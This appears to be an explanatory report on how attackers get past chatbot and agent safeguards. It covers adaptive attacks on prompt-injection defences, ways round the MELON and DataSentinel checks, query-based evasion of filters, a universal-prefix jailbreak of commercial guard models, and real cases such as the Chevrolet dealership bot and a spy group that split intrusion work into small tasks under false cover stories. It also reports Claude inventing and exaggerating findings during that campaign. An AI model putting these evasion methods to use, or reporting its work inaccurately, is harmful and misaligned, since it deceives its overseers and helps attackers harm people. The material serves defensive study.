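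Those success rates are out of date because developers have since blocked many old attacks, as GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's static test suggest. The two explanations have held up better. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses them to classify attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

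*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of both problems in one experiment, which used harmful text left unfinished for the model to continue. Training the model on three kinds of unfinished text did not protect it against other kinds, and the model became more vulnerable to most of those. The paper attributes part of the difficulty to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing the text coherently.

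Wei and colleagues attributed mismatched generalisation to the narrower range of safety training, but *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that this is only part of the cause. In simulated drone flights and customer-records work, models learned to imitate a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over less well to new tasks. Karne's results also broaden the account, since the wording that got past refusals was ordinary, indirect English rather than a code. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) addresses the problem by training a model to give a disguised request the same refusal as the plain one.

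To exploit this conflict, an attacker needs a general understanding of how language models behave. Knowing the shop's rules may help him choose what to ask for, but it doesn't make the model comply.

### What knowledge does to repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

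Suppose a customer invents stories without knowing the shop's rules, and one story in a hundred earns a refund. After 100 stories, her chance of at least one refund is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If knowing the rules raises her success rate to one in twenty, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. She would need 69 attempts for an even chance of a refund at the lower rate, but only 14 at the higher one. With a thousand free attempts, she would almost certainly succeed either way, and knowing the rules would only save her time. The knowledge helps more when attempts cost money or attract attention.

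In tests by Nakash and colleagues, knowing the policy raised *p*. Their full attacker succeeded in 70% of attempts against an airline agent built on GPT-4o, an older model. Without the part that analyses the policy, it succeeded in 55%. A simulated customer who just asked for the forbidden thing succeeded in 42.5%. Knowledge of the policy did little on its own. When the researchers kept the analysis but removed the part that turns it into a false story, the rate was 46.6%.

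The same experiment shows why the formula can mislead. At 70% per attempt, four independent attempts would succeed at least once in over 99% of cases. The actual figure was 85%, because three of the 20 forbidden requests failed all four times. Some requests are harder than others, which an average doesn't show. If the shop's assistant accepted every story about lamps and none about coats, a hundred stories about a coat would all fail.

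Learning has the opposite effect, because a failed attempt reveals something about the defence and so raises the next attempt's chance of success. Sun and colleagues compared two automated attackers that split up forbidden tasks. The one with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while the one that learned from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time. An attacker who starts without knowledge of the defence can therefore acquire some, provided that the service lets him keep trying.

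The chance of success may not stay the same from one attempt to the next. After a third torn coat, the shop might close the customer's account or send all her claims to staff, and her chance would drop sharply. The formula shows why a small increase in *p* can matter, but it can't predict how often a real attacker will succeed.

### When the knowledge is worth little

Suppose the shop now pays for a damaged lamp only after the warehouse has received it and a worker has recorded the damage. A dishonest customer could read this rule word for word and gain almost nothing, because the payment no longer depends on what she says in the chat. She could break the lamp herself, but then she would have to give it up. Abbas and Xu recommend the same principle for identity. They argue that a separate security system should establish it and that the conversation should never change it.

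A check outside the conversation helps only if it covers the fact that determines whether an action breaks the rules. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added fixed checks to a simulated shop's assistant, using the shop's database and the details of each proposed action. Averaged over six models, the failure rate under attack fell only from 39% to 31%. Such checks can miss a violation that is apparent only from the conversation.

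Those tests also show how much attackers can do without inside knowledge. The attackers were simulated customers who never saw the assistant's policy, system prompt or list of tools. One tried to have a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address, without the approval that the policy required. Without added defences, the assistants failed in 28% to 48% of the tasks, depending on the model. These figures overstate the number of successful attacks, because an assistant also failed if it resisted the forbidden request but didn't complete a legitimate one later.

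These attackers were also partly informed, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues had written a plausible story and a series of persuasive tactics for each situation. When the simulated customer had the same goal and facts but no prepared tactics, the failure rate was between 12% and 29%. But an unrelated, honest request earlier in the conversation, which a customer could think of without a leaked document, raised the average failure rate from 39% to 56%.

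The same is true of several other attacks. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the model that divided up tasks a description of the software and the task, but not the agents' rules. Karne did not tailor the softer wordings to any particular guard model. At the shop, a customer who has never seen the assistant's instructions can still guess that damaged goods get special treatment, because they do in most shops.

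## How much does knowledge of a defence add in experiments?

Suppose the shop hires two testers to trick its assistant into paying refunds. One has read the assistant's instructions and gets 800 tries, while the other hasn't read them and gets one. If the first tester does much better, the shop can't tell how much of the difference came from reading the instructions. A fair comparison would use equally skilled testers and give them the same number of tries and the same view of the results.

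Few experiments on chatbot defences isolate the effect of knowing the defence. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, which is the best-known evidence that defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. But their attackers often gained knowledge, feedback and extra tries at the same time.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the twelve defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to block known jailbreaks. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four are guard models: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, MELON and DataSentinel, depend on something the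 attacker isn't supposed to know.

In all four kinds of attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes an input, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which small changes to the text would help. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack by rewarding it for attempts that score well. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people carried out the fourth kind of attack, in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

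Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they expected to work best on each defence, so no defence faced all four attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

### From a fixed attack to an adaptive one

For the defences other than DataSentinel, the researchers used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for testing prompt injection against AI agents. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the adaptive search. The search succeeds in a scenario if any of its attempts works, and the last column covers only the scenarios where it succeeded.

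| Defence | Underlying model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 22 |
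| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Nasr and colleagues also report a larger gap for the two prompting defences, with attack success rising from as low as 1% under the fixed attack to above 95% under the search. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model that already resists the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack got past the two defences 28% and 21% of the time. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate against their own defence, close to the 5% in the table but far below the search's 96%.

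The rows without a defence are the most useful for judging how much knowledge adds. On undefended Gemini, success rose from 30% to 100%, although there was no defence for the attacker to know about. Success rose by almost the same amount with Spotlighting, so that rise probably came from the search itself, which makes many attempts and learns from each. Spotlighting added only one query to the attacker's median.

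PIGuard held up best. It stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini, and the search needed more than three times as many queries as without a defence. However, the agent completed only 39% of legitimate tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Blocking a lot of legitimate work doesn't guarantee security, since Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios.

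Several attackers had help that a customer at the shop would lack. The search had access to a guard model's verdict and confidence score. The attackers trained by reinforcement learning received the method section of the paper describing each defence. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly attributes success rates above 90% to complete knowledge combined with ample resources.

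### Defences that rely on a secret

The MELON defence allows a more direct measurement. It runs the model twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a neutral task in its place (*MELON*, 2025). Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to compare two lamps, and a review of one lamp contains a hidden instruction to pay someone a refund. If both runs try to pay the refund, the review probably prompted it, because the neutral task gave no reason to. MELON then treats the payment as an attack.

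Nasr and colleagues first ran their search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without telling the attacker about the defence. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios because it happened to find instructions that the model followed only in the real run. They then simulated an attacker with full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation. This attacker soon learned to make the hidden instruction depend on the task, so that the neutral run showed nothing suspicious, and it succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

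Knowledge therefore added 19 percentage points and cut the attacker's failures from 24% to 5%. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge than any other in the study, but it covers only one defence on one model. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run, so knowledge should matter more here than for most defences. The search also gives quite different results each time it is repeated, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

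In *DataSentinel* (2025), the secret is instead a random key, seven characters long in the experiments. A detection model receives each piece of untrusted text with an instruction to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the text has apparently distracted the model, and the system treats the text as contaminated.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker got past this defence by writing text that redefined the main model's task, for example from judging the mood of a message to judging whether it was spam. The detection model still repeated the key, while the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

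This attacker needed more than a description of the defence. It had the method section from the start, but its early attempts were simple and the system refused them. Midway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Its score also depended on how likely the detection model was to produce the key, which an outsider couldn't observe. The result shows that DataSentinel can fail, but not how well someone would do with the paper alone.

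### Attackers who did not know about the defence

Nobody told the people in the competition that a defence might be in place. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, change their text and try again. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the competition and the search had in common, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the human contestants, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Still, the contestants' success can't have come from inside knowledge of the defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers that knowledge, which would make the test harder than theirs.

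Individual submissions seldom worked. In the scenario that used it, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. That reduction could greatly help an operator who notices repeated attempts, though it wouldn't stop an attacker with unlimited tries. But these rates are noisy. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, perhaps because some people tried harder than others.

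Whether a defence seems to work can also depend on the number of attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attacks for up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement lasted between 247 and 277 rounds before they failed badly, so a test of 200 rounds would have missed those failures.

### What the twelve results cover

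Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence the way its designers had, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. They also tested most defences alone, whereas a commercial chatbot usually has several. One of the combinations they did test paired PIGuard with MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist attacks. The search beat this pair in 64% of scenarios, compared with 61% when PIGuard guarded the ordinary Llama model, so using the trained model brought no measurable gain in that case.

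The researchers left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have failed against these in most of the chosen scenarios, because the hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan. Such defences suit only some tasks, but without them the twelve results don't apply to every available design.

The designers of the twelve defences do not appear to have published a direct reply. Later work on MetaSecAlign supports the criticism. In *SecOPD* (2026), on a different benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 28.9% of the time, while an attacker trained specifically against it succeeded 94.0% of the time. The paper also introduces a new defence, itself named SecOPD, which a separately trained attacker of the same type beat only 9.0% of the time. Other attackers may still find weaknesses that this one missed.

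### The same cycle in image recognition

Researchers had already seen this with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten ways of detecting altered images. They considered three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its type but had no access to the trained version, and one who knew everything about it.

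One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attack targeted the detector as well, it succeeded every time, and the pictures needed only about 10% more alteration. The same basic algorithm produced both sets of pictures, so the comparison is fairly clean. But the attacker in the second case knew the detector's internal parameters and could use them to calculate how to evade it, which a written description of the detector would not have allowed.

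Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why some defences had looked stronger than they were. Of the nine defences they examined from a leading machine-learning conference, seven made it hard to calculate which changes to an image would help an attack. The usual attacks failed, but images that could fool the model still existed. New attacks that worked around the obstacle broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

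One of the other two defences trained the model on attacks that were continually updated during training, and the model still classified 47% of altered images correctly. This approach has lasted better than most, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it scales poorly to larger models and makes them less accurate on ordinary images.

Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but the defences could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each attack had to be carefully tailored to the defence.

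That conclusion looks weaker for language models. The search in the 2025 study used one general method against eight defences, although people collectively still did better. Automated attacks had improved by late 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a public competition worked less than 1% of the time when reused on recent Gemini models. The paper's own automated attacker, a team of 16 AI agents that share notes, succeeded in 34% of scenarios against the newest of these models, Gemini 4 Argon.

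### Varying what the attacker knows

An attacker can know how a defence works before starting, or learn from its responses during the attack. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". A few 2026 studies help to separate the two, though none perfectly.

The test most like the shop's situation is in an appendix to *Persona Guardrail*, a paper by researchers at Uber. They used six language models to attack their guard model, with several turns to try again after a failure. Some attackers knew only the guard's general design. Others also knew which model it used and how its prompt was structured, and the best informed had the exact list of requests it allowed. Having this list helped attackers most, but knowing which model the guard used didn't help once they knew a guard was present.

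Even with the list, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time, and in all the other conditions the guard blocked at least 90% of attacks. The benefit of the list therefore seems modest, but the attackers' own safety training made them refuse to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks, and a determined person wouldn't refuse. Someone who can download the guard model and practise on it might also gain more from knowing which model it is than these attackers did.

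In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave informed and uninformed attackers ten attempts each at every one of 30 scenarios. The defence strips instructions out of untrusted text before the model answers. The informed attacker could build a copy of that step to practise on. The uninformed attacker saw only the final answers and had a separate model to judge whether each attempt had worked. The defence held in 87% of scenarios against both. With only 30 scenarios, the true rate for either attacker could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 95%, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

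*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for medical AI systems against two kinds of attack. Three attacks were designed with knowledge of how the defence worked, one for each of its steps, and they succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. A fourth used no knowledge of the defence but rewrote its text after each answer, and it succeeded in 27% to 35%. The fourth attack therefore did better with feedback alone than the others did with knowledge but no such feedback. But it was also stronger against the undefended systems, where it succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases, compared with 19% to 52% for the other three, so feedback doesn't fully explain the difference.

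Attackers with full access to a model's internals can defeat a defence even when they get no extra computing power to do it. *Heads of Security* (2026) selected 100 AgentDojo cases in which a fixed attack had failed against three models, then gave white-box attackers the same amount of computing power against each model. They succeeded in 95% of cases against the model without a special defence, 100% against the one with SecAlign training and 90% against the one with the paper's new defence. All of the attackers had full access, so these figures don't show how much worse an outsider would have done.

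Kurakin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of particular kinds of information. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model perform an unrelated and usually harmless action, and only the first 150 queries counted. When the attacker could read the target model's private reasoning, its success rate rose from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon, and by two percentage points against each of two older models.

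Using a more capable attacker made a bigger difference than letting the attacker see the reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker raised the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 27% to 66%.

Both of those attackers began with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Without these strategies, the weaker attacker's success rate fell from 27% to 9%, but the stronger one's fell only from 66% to 65%. In another test, the attackers began with no strategies and recorded what worked as they moved from one scenario to the next. The weaker attacker then succeeded in 39% of scenarios and the stronger one in 95%. The stronger attacker therefore gained far more from its own experience with the current model than from strategies that had worked on the older one.

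## How far can an attacker get without inside knowledge?

Suppose a customer knows that a shop's assistant can pay small refunds without staff approval, but doesn't know the limit. She assumes it is a whole number of pounds from £1 to £1,024. She asks for £513, and the request goes to staff, so the limit must be £512 or less. Her requests for £257 and £129 also go to staff, but the assistant pays £65. Each answer halves the range, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, the tenth leaves only one possible value, £100. She has found the limit without seeing the system prompt, although staff now have six odd requests from her to review.

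The attacker's search is quick because each question she asks is about as likely to get a yes as a no. A yes-or-no answer carries the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If only one request in a thousand succeeds, each answer carries about 0.01 bits on average, because she could have predicted nearly all of them.

### Why words are harder to search than amounts

Now suppose she wants the shop's input guard model to pass a request for a neighbour's address. She can change the story, tone, length or language, but these changes don't lie on one scale, and no story is halfway between two others. If the guard model blocks fifty versions, she learns that those fifty fail, but not which came closest to passing.

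Many of the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had information that helped them judge their progress, such as a guard model's confidence score. But the guard models around commercial chatbots usually reveal only whether they have blocked a message. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), a research summary from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, explains that when a strong guard model blocks every attempt, an attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped.

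### Evading a spam filter by asking it questions

Spammers had a similar problem two decades ago. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries someone would need to get past a filter without knowing its settings. They studied linear classifiers, which add up points. The shop might use one to screen refund claims, giving three points for a new account, two for a missing photograph and so on, and sending any claim with more than five points to staff. The filter blocks an item when *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ > *T*, where each *x* is a feature of the item, each *w* is the filter's weight for that feature, and *T* is the threshold.

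Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker knows which features the filter looks at, but not their weights or the threshold. She can submit any item and see whether the filter blocks it. She starts with one blocked item and one allowed one. She also has an ideal item, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and any change to it makes it less useful to her. She only needs to find an allowed item that is close enough to her ideal, not to learn everything about the filter.

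When features can take any value, as amounts of money roughly can, the attacker can get as close as she likes to the evasion that compromises her original item least. She first changes the blocked item into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips, which reveals a feature that matters. She can then measure the weights of the other features with searches much like the one for the refund limit. Finally, she changes whichever feature lowers the score most relative to how much the change compromises the item. The number of queries grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

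Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, have no values in between to test. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether one such feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The attacker can still evade the filter without working it out in full. She starts from the allowed item and makes it more like her ideal, keeping only the changes that the filter accepts. If all changes are equally undesirable to her, she can find an item with at most twice the minimum number of changes in a polynomial number of queries.

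Other kinds of rule can be much harder to discover by guessing. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows only two exact items. The attacker knows one and wants the other, but she learns almost nothing from each blocked guess, so she needs luck or an exponentially long search. A good password is hard to guess for much the same reason. The £100 limit is easier to find because every wrong guess narrows the range.

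They tested the method for yes-or-no features on two spam filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could change only words from a given list. Depending on the filter and the list, the median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and the median number of words changed ranged from 10 to 34. At least half of the disguised messages changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude runs that could not start because the search found no word that changed the verdict, which made up 16.3% of runs with one filter and 27.6% with the other.

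The length of the word list mattered more than the choice of words. Against one of the filters, a spammer with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries. The median was 25,000 with the 1,000 most common words and 23,000 with 1,000 random words, so knowing which words were common saved no queries.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the theory to filters in which either the blocked items or the allowed items form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. Polynomially many queries are still enough, and the attacker doesn't have to map the whole boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) showed that when the blocked items form the convex set, any method needs, in the worst case, at least as many queries as there are features. An attacker without inside knowledge therefore needs extra queries, but far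 fewer than guessing a password would take.

All this assumes the filter stays the same while the attacker studies it. Lowd and Meek left open what happens if its owner retrains it often or if it gives inconsistent answers. A modern guard model is also far more complicated than a sum of points, so none of these guarantees applies to it.

### A universal jailbreak from one bit per query

In February 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute showed that a similar automated search can work against commercial guard models (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). The search looks for a prefix, a piece of text that makes a guard model pass the forbidden question after it. It tries out changes to the prefix on test cases that the guard model might either block or allow, and moves from easy cases to hard ones. Its only feedback is whether the guard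 model blocked each query.

In November 2025, the researchers attacked OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 and the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse. They then put the prefix from their search in front of questions they had not used in the search. They scored each answer by how many specific technical details it contained.

| Guard model | Queries | Cost of queries | Average score before | Average score after | Best of 50 tries |
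|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 0% | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with simple follow-up prompting | same search | same search | 0% | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The averages leave out empty responses, so a typical attempt would yield less than these averages. The researchers also used different questions for the two companies, so the table can't show whose guard model was weaker.

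Making many attempts would not have been enough without a way to learn from them. The researchers built a much simpler guard model by prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model. Random prefixes never got past it, whereas the full method succeeded in 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A prefix developed on a single question also began to work on many others, making it a universal jailbreak. Davies and colleagues say they don't yet understand why prefixes carry over so readily.

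The low dollar cost is misleading because it covers only the queries, not the months spent developing the method. According to the AI Security Institute, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The prefix also got past only the guard model. The team used a separate jailbreak, which people had found by hand, to stop the main model from refusing. The institute considers that step much easier than getting past the guard model.

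The most important condition is that the companies had exempted the team's accounts from bans. Davies and colleagues say the repeated blocks would probably have got a standard account banned, so $330 and an ordinary account would probably not have been enough to get the same result. The team withheld its code, some details of the method and the prefixes that worked on the commercial systems. It told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it and began work on countermeasures.

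Davies and colleagues knew something about Anthropic's classifiers, since they cite the company's published description of them, but their search used no scores, internal parameters or written rules. It needed a verdict that the attacker could see and that stayed the same when the same text was resubmitted. They did not try it on guard models whose verdicts vary a lot by chance.

### What published tricks can do

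Attackers can jailbreak some leading models using publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, combined more than 60 of these techniques and tried the results on four leading models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either would cost more than $14,200.

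General expertise made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations of tricks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided ones. The experts' advantage came at least partly from knowing which published tricks work well together, which doesn't require access to a company's secrets.

FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol, but Penligent, a security company, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI patched those specific jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Outside testers sometimes receive more information than a customer would, so these results don't show what someone could achieve with an ordinary account. FAR.AI describes its standard as modest and says that meeting it does not make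 a model secure.

### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

A bypass is of little use if it spoils the answer. Suppose a customer writes her refund request in a code that the shop's input guard model can't read. The main model decodes it but gets one digit of the order number wrong, so the permission check rejects the lookup and she gets no refund.

Jailbreaking a model can reduce its ability to answer questions correctly, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of harmless biology and science questions. They defined the loss as the share of a model's normal score that it lost when jailbroken. On one set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, normally scored 64.6% but averaged 39.1% when jailbroken, a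 loss of 39%. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a loss of only 5.5%.

Across all five sets, the average loss at that setting was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Much of the difference arose because nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, often failed to decode the question. Losses also tended to be larger on questions that demand more reasoning than on recall questions, but the researchers treat this as suggestive because they had only five sets.

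A strong model can still be more useful than a weaker one after a jailbreak reduces its performance. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored a non-jailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. An attacker may therefore gain more from tricking a new model than from using an older one that answers freely.

The averages are a poor guide to the attacks that matter most, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers. Some elaborate ciphers still got past them between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers, and reduced the ability of each of the three models they protected by less than 5%. The loss was about 2% for Opus 4.6 at its highest setting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the attack's prefix does so little damage because it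 leaves the question unchanged, so the main model can ignore the prefix and answer.

In their test, each exchange was judged separately, so the results don't show whether Anthropic would have noticed an outsider running the long search that produces such a prefix.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, the researchers applied nine of the jailbreaks to Opus 4.6 as it carried out biology research with tools and helper agents, and its scores fell by 40% on average. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered performance much more than it had on single questions, but the researchers attribute this to text that accompanied the prefix, and an attacker could probably adapt that text. In Penligent's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, jailbreaks worked on long cybersecurity tasks and seemed to leave the model's performance on public tests intact, which also suggests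 that such losses are avoidable.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and harmless questions may be an imperfect substitute for harmful ones. They tried ten ways of prompting each jailbroken model and reported the best result, as a determined attacker would. They conclude that developers should not count on a jailbreak making a model less capable.

### What hiding a design buys

A customer who has read the shop's instructions can ask for £100 in the first request, while one who hasn't needs ten requests, six of which go to staff. Keeping the instructions secret therefore adds nine requests and creates a pattern that somebody might notice. The shop benefits from that pattern only if it monitors activity by account.

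The search against the commercial guard models was far longer and more conspicuous. It used 660,000 queries, which is 660 per account even when spread over a thousand accounts. Nobody has repeated the search with inside knowledge, so it is impossible to say how many fewer queries an informed attacker would need. Many of the queries may have been needed because the guard model was strong, rather than because its details were secret.

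Stronger safeguards make models harder to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. Still, the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

Only one outsider needs to do the search, because she can share the result. The customer can post the £100 figure on a forum for others to use. A universal jailbreak can spread in the same way, and whoever receives it can use it without sending the hundreds of thousands of queries that might have given its discoverer away. It stops working only when the developer changes the defence enough to block it.

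## How have deployed chatbots been bypassed in practice?

The people known to have bypassed chatbots in everyday use mostly told the chatbot what to do or gave a false reason for their request, and it complied. These methods are much simpler than searching through hundreds of thousands of queries, which can also get past a guardrail.

In an early customer-service case, a visitor bypassed a chatbot without needing to know its instructions. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. The visitor told it to agree with whatever the customer said, then offered one dollar for a new SUV. The assistant accepted the offer and called it legally binding. The chat window had a label naming ChatGPT, and anyone who had used ChatGPT could guess that the assistant would follow orders typed into the chat.

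The visitor never got the car, because the assistant could only write text and the dealership didn't honour the offer. The invented shop's assistant can pay refunds, so the same trick might cost the shop money unless a permission check stopped the payment.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state and had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

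Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Such firms do break into clients' networks with permission, and Claude could not tell from the conversation whether these operators had permission.

Their software also divided each intrusion into jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave the jobs to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, like the two £80 refunds for the coat. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

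The volume and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the group. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. Account-level monitoring caught what checks on individual requests had let through, but too late to prevent every intrusion. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

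Even after the group got past the guardrails, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic's account gives no sign that the group had seen hidden instructions or studied the company's classifiers. The operators needed to know that Claude helps with authorised security tests, which any user could learn by asking for that help. However, the account doesn't include their messages or a count of Claude's refusals, so outsiders can't tell how many cover stories failed before one worked.

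### What attackers left in their logs

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave records of conversations on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of records it had recovered from attackers' machines. Cisco sells security products, including guardrails for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that existing guardrails work poorly.

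Talos found that users most often claimed to own the target or to have permission, and the model complied without proof. Some users said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack systems built for the purpose. Others mentioned a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

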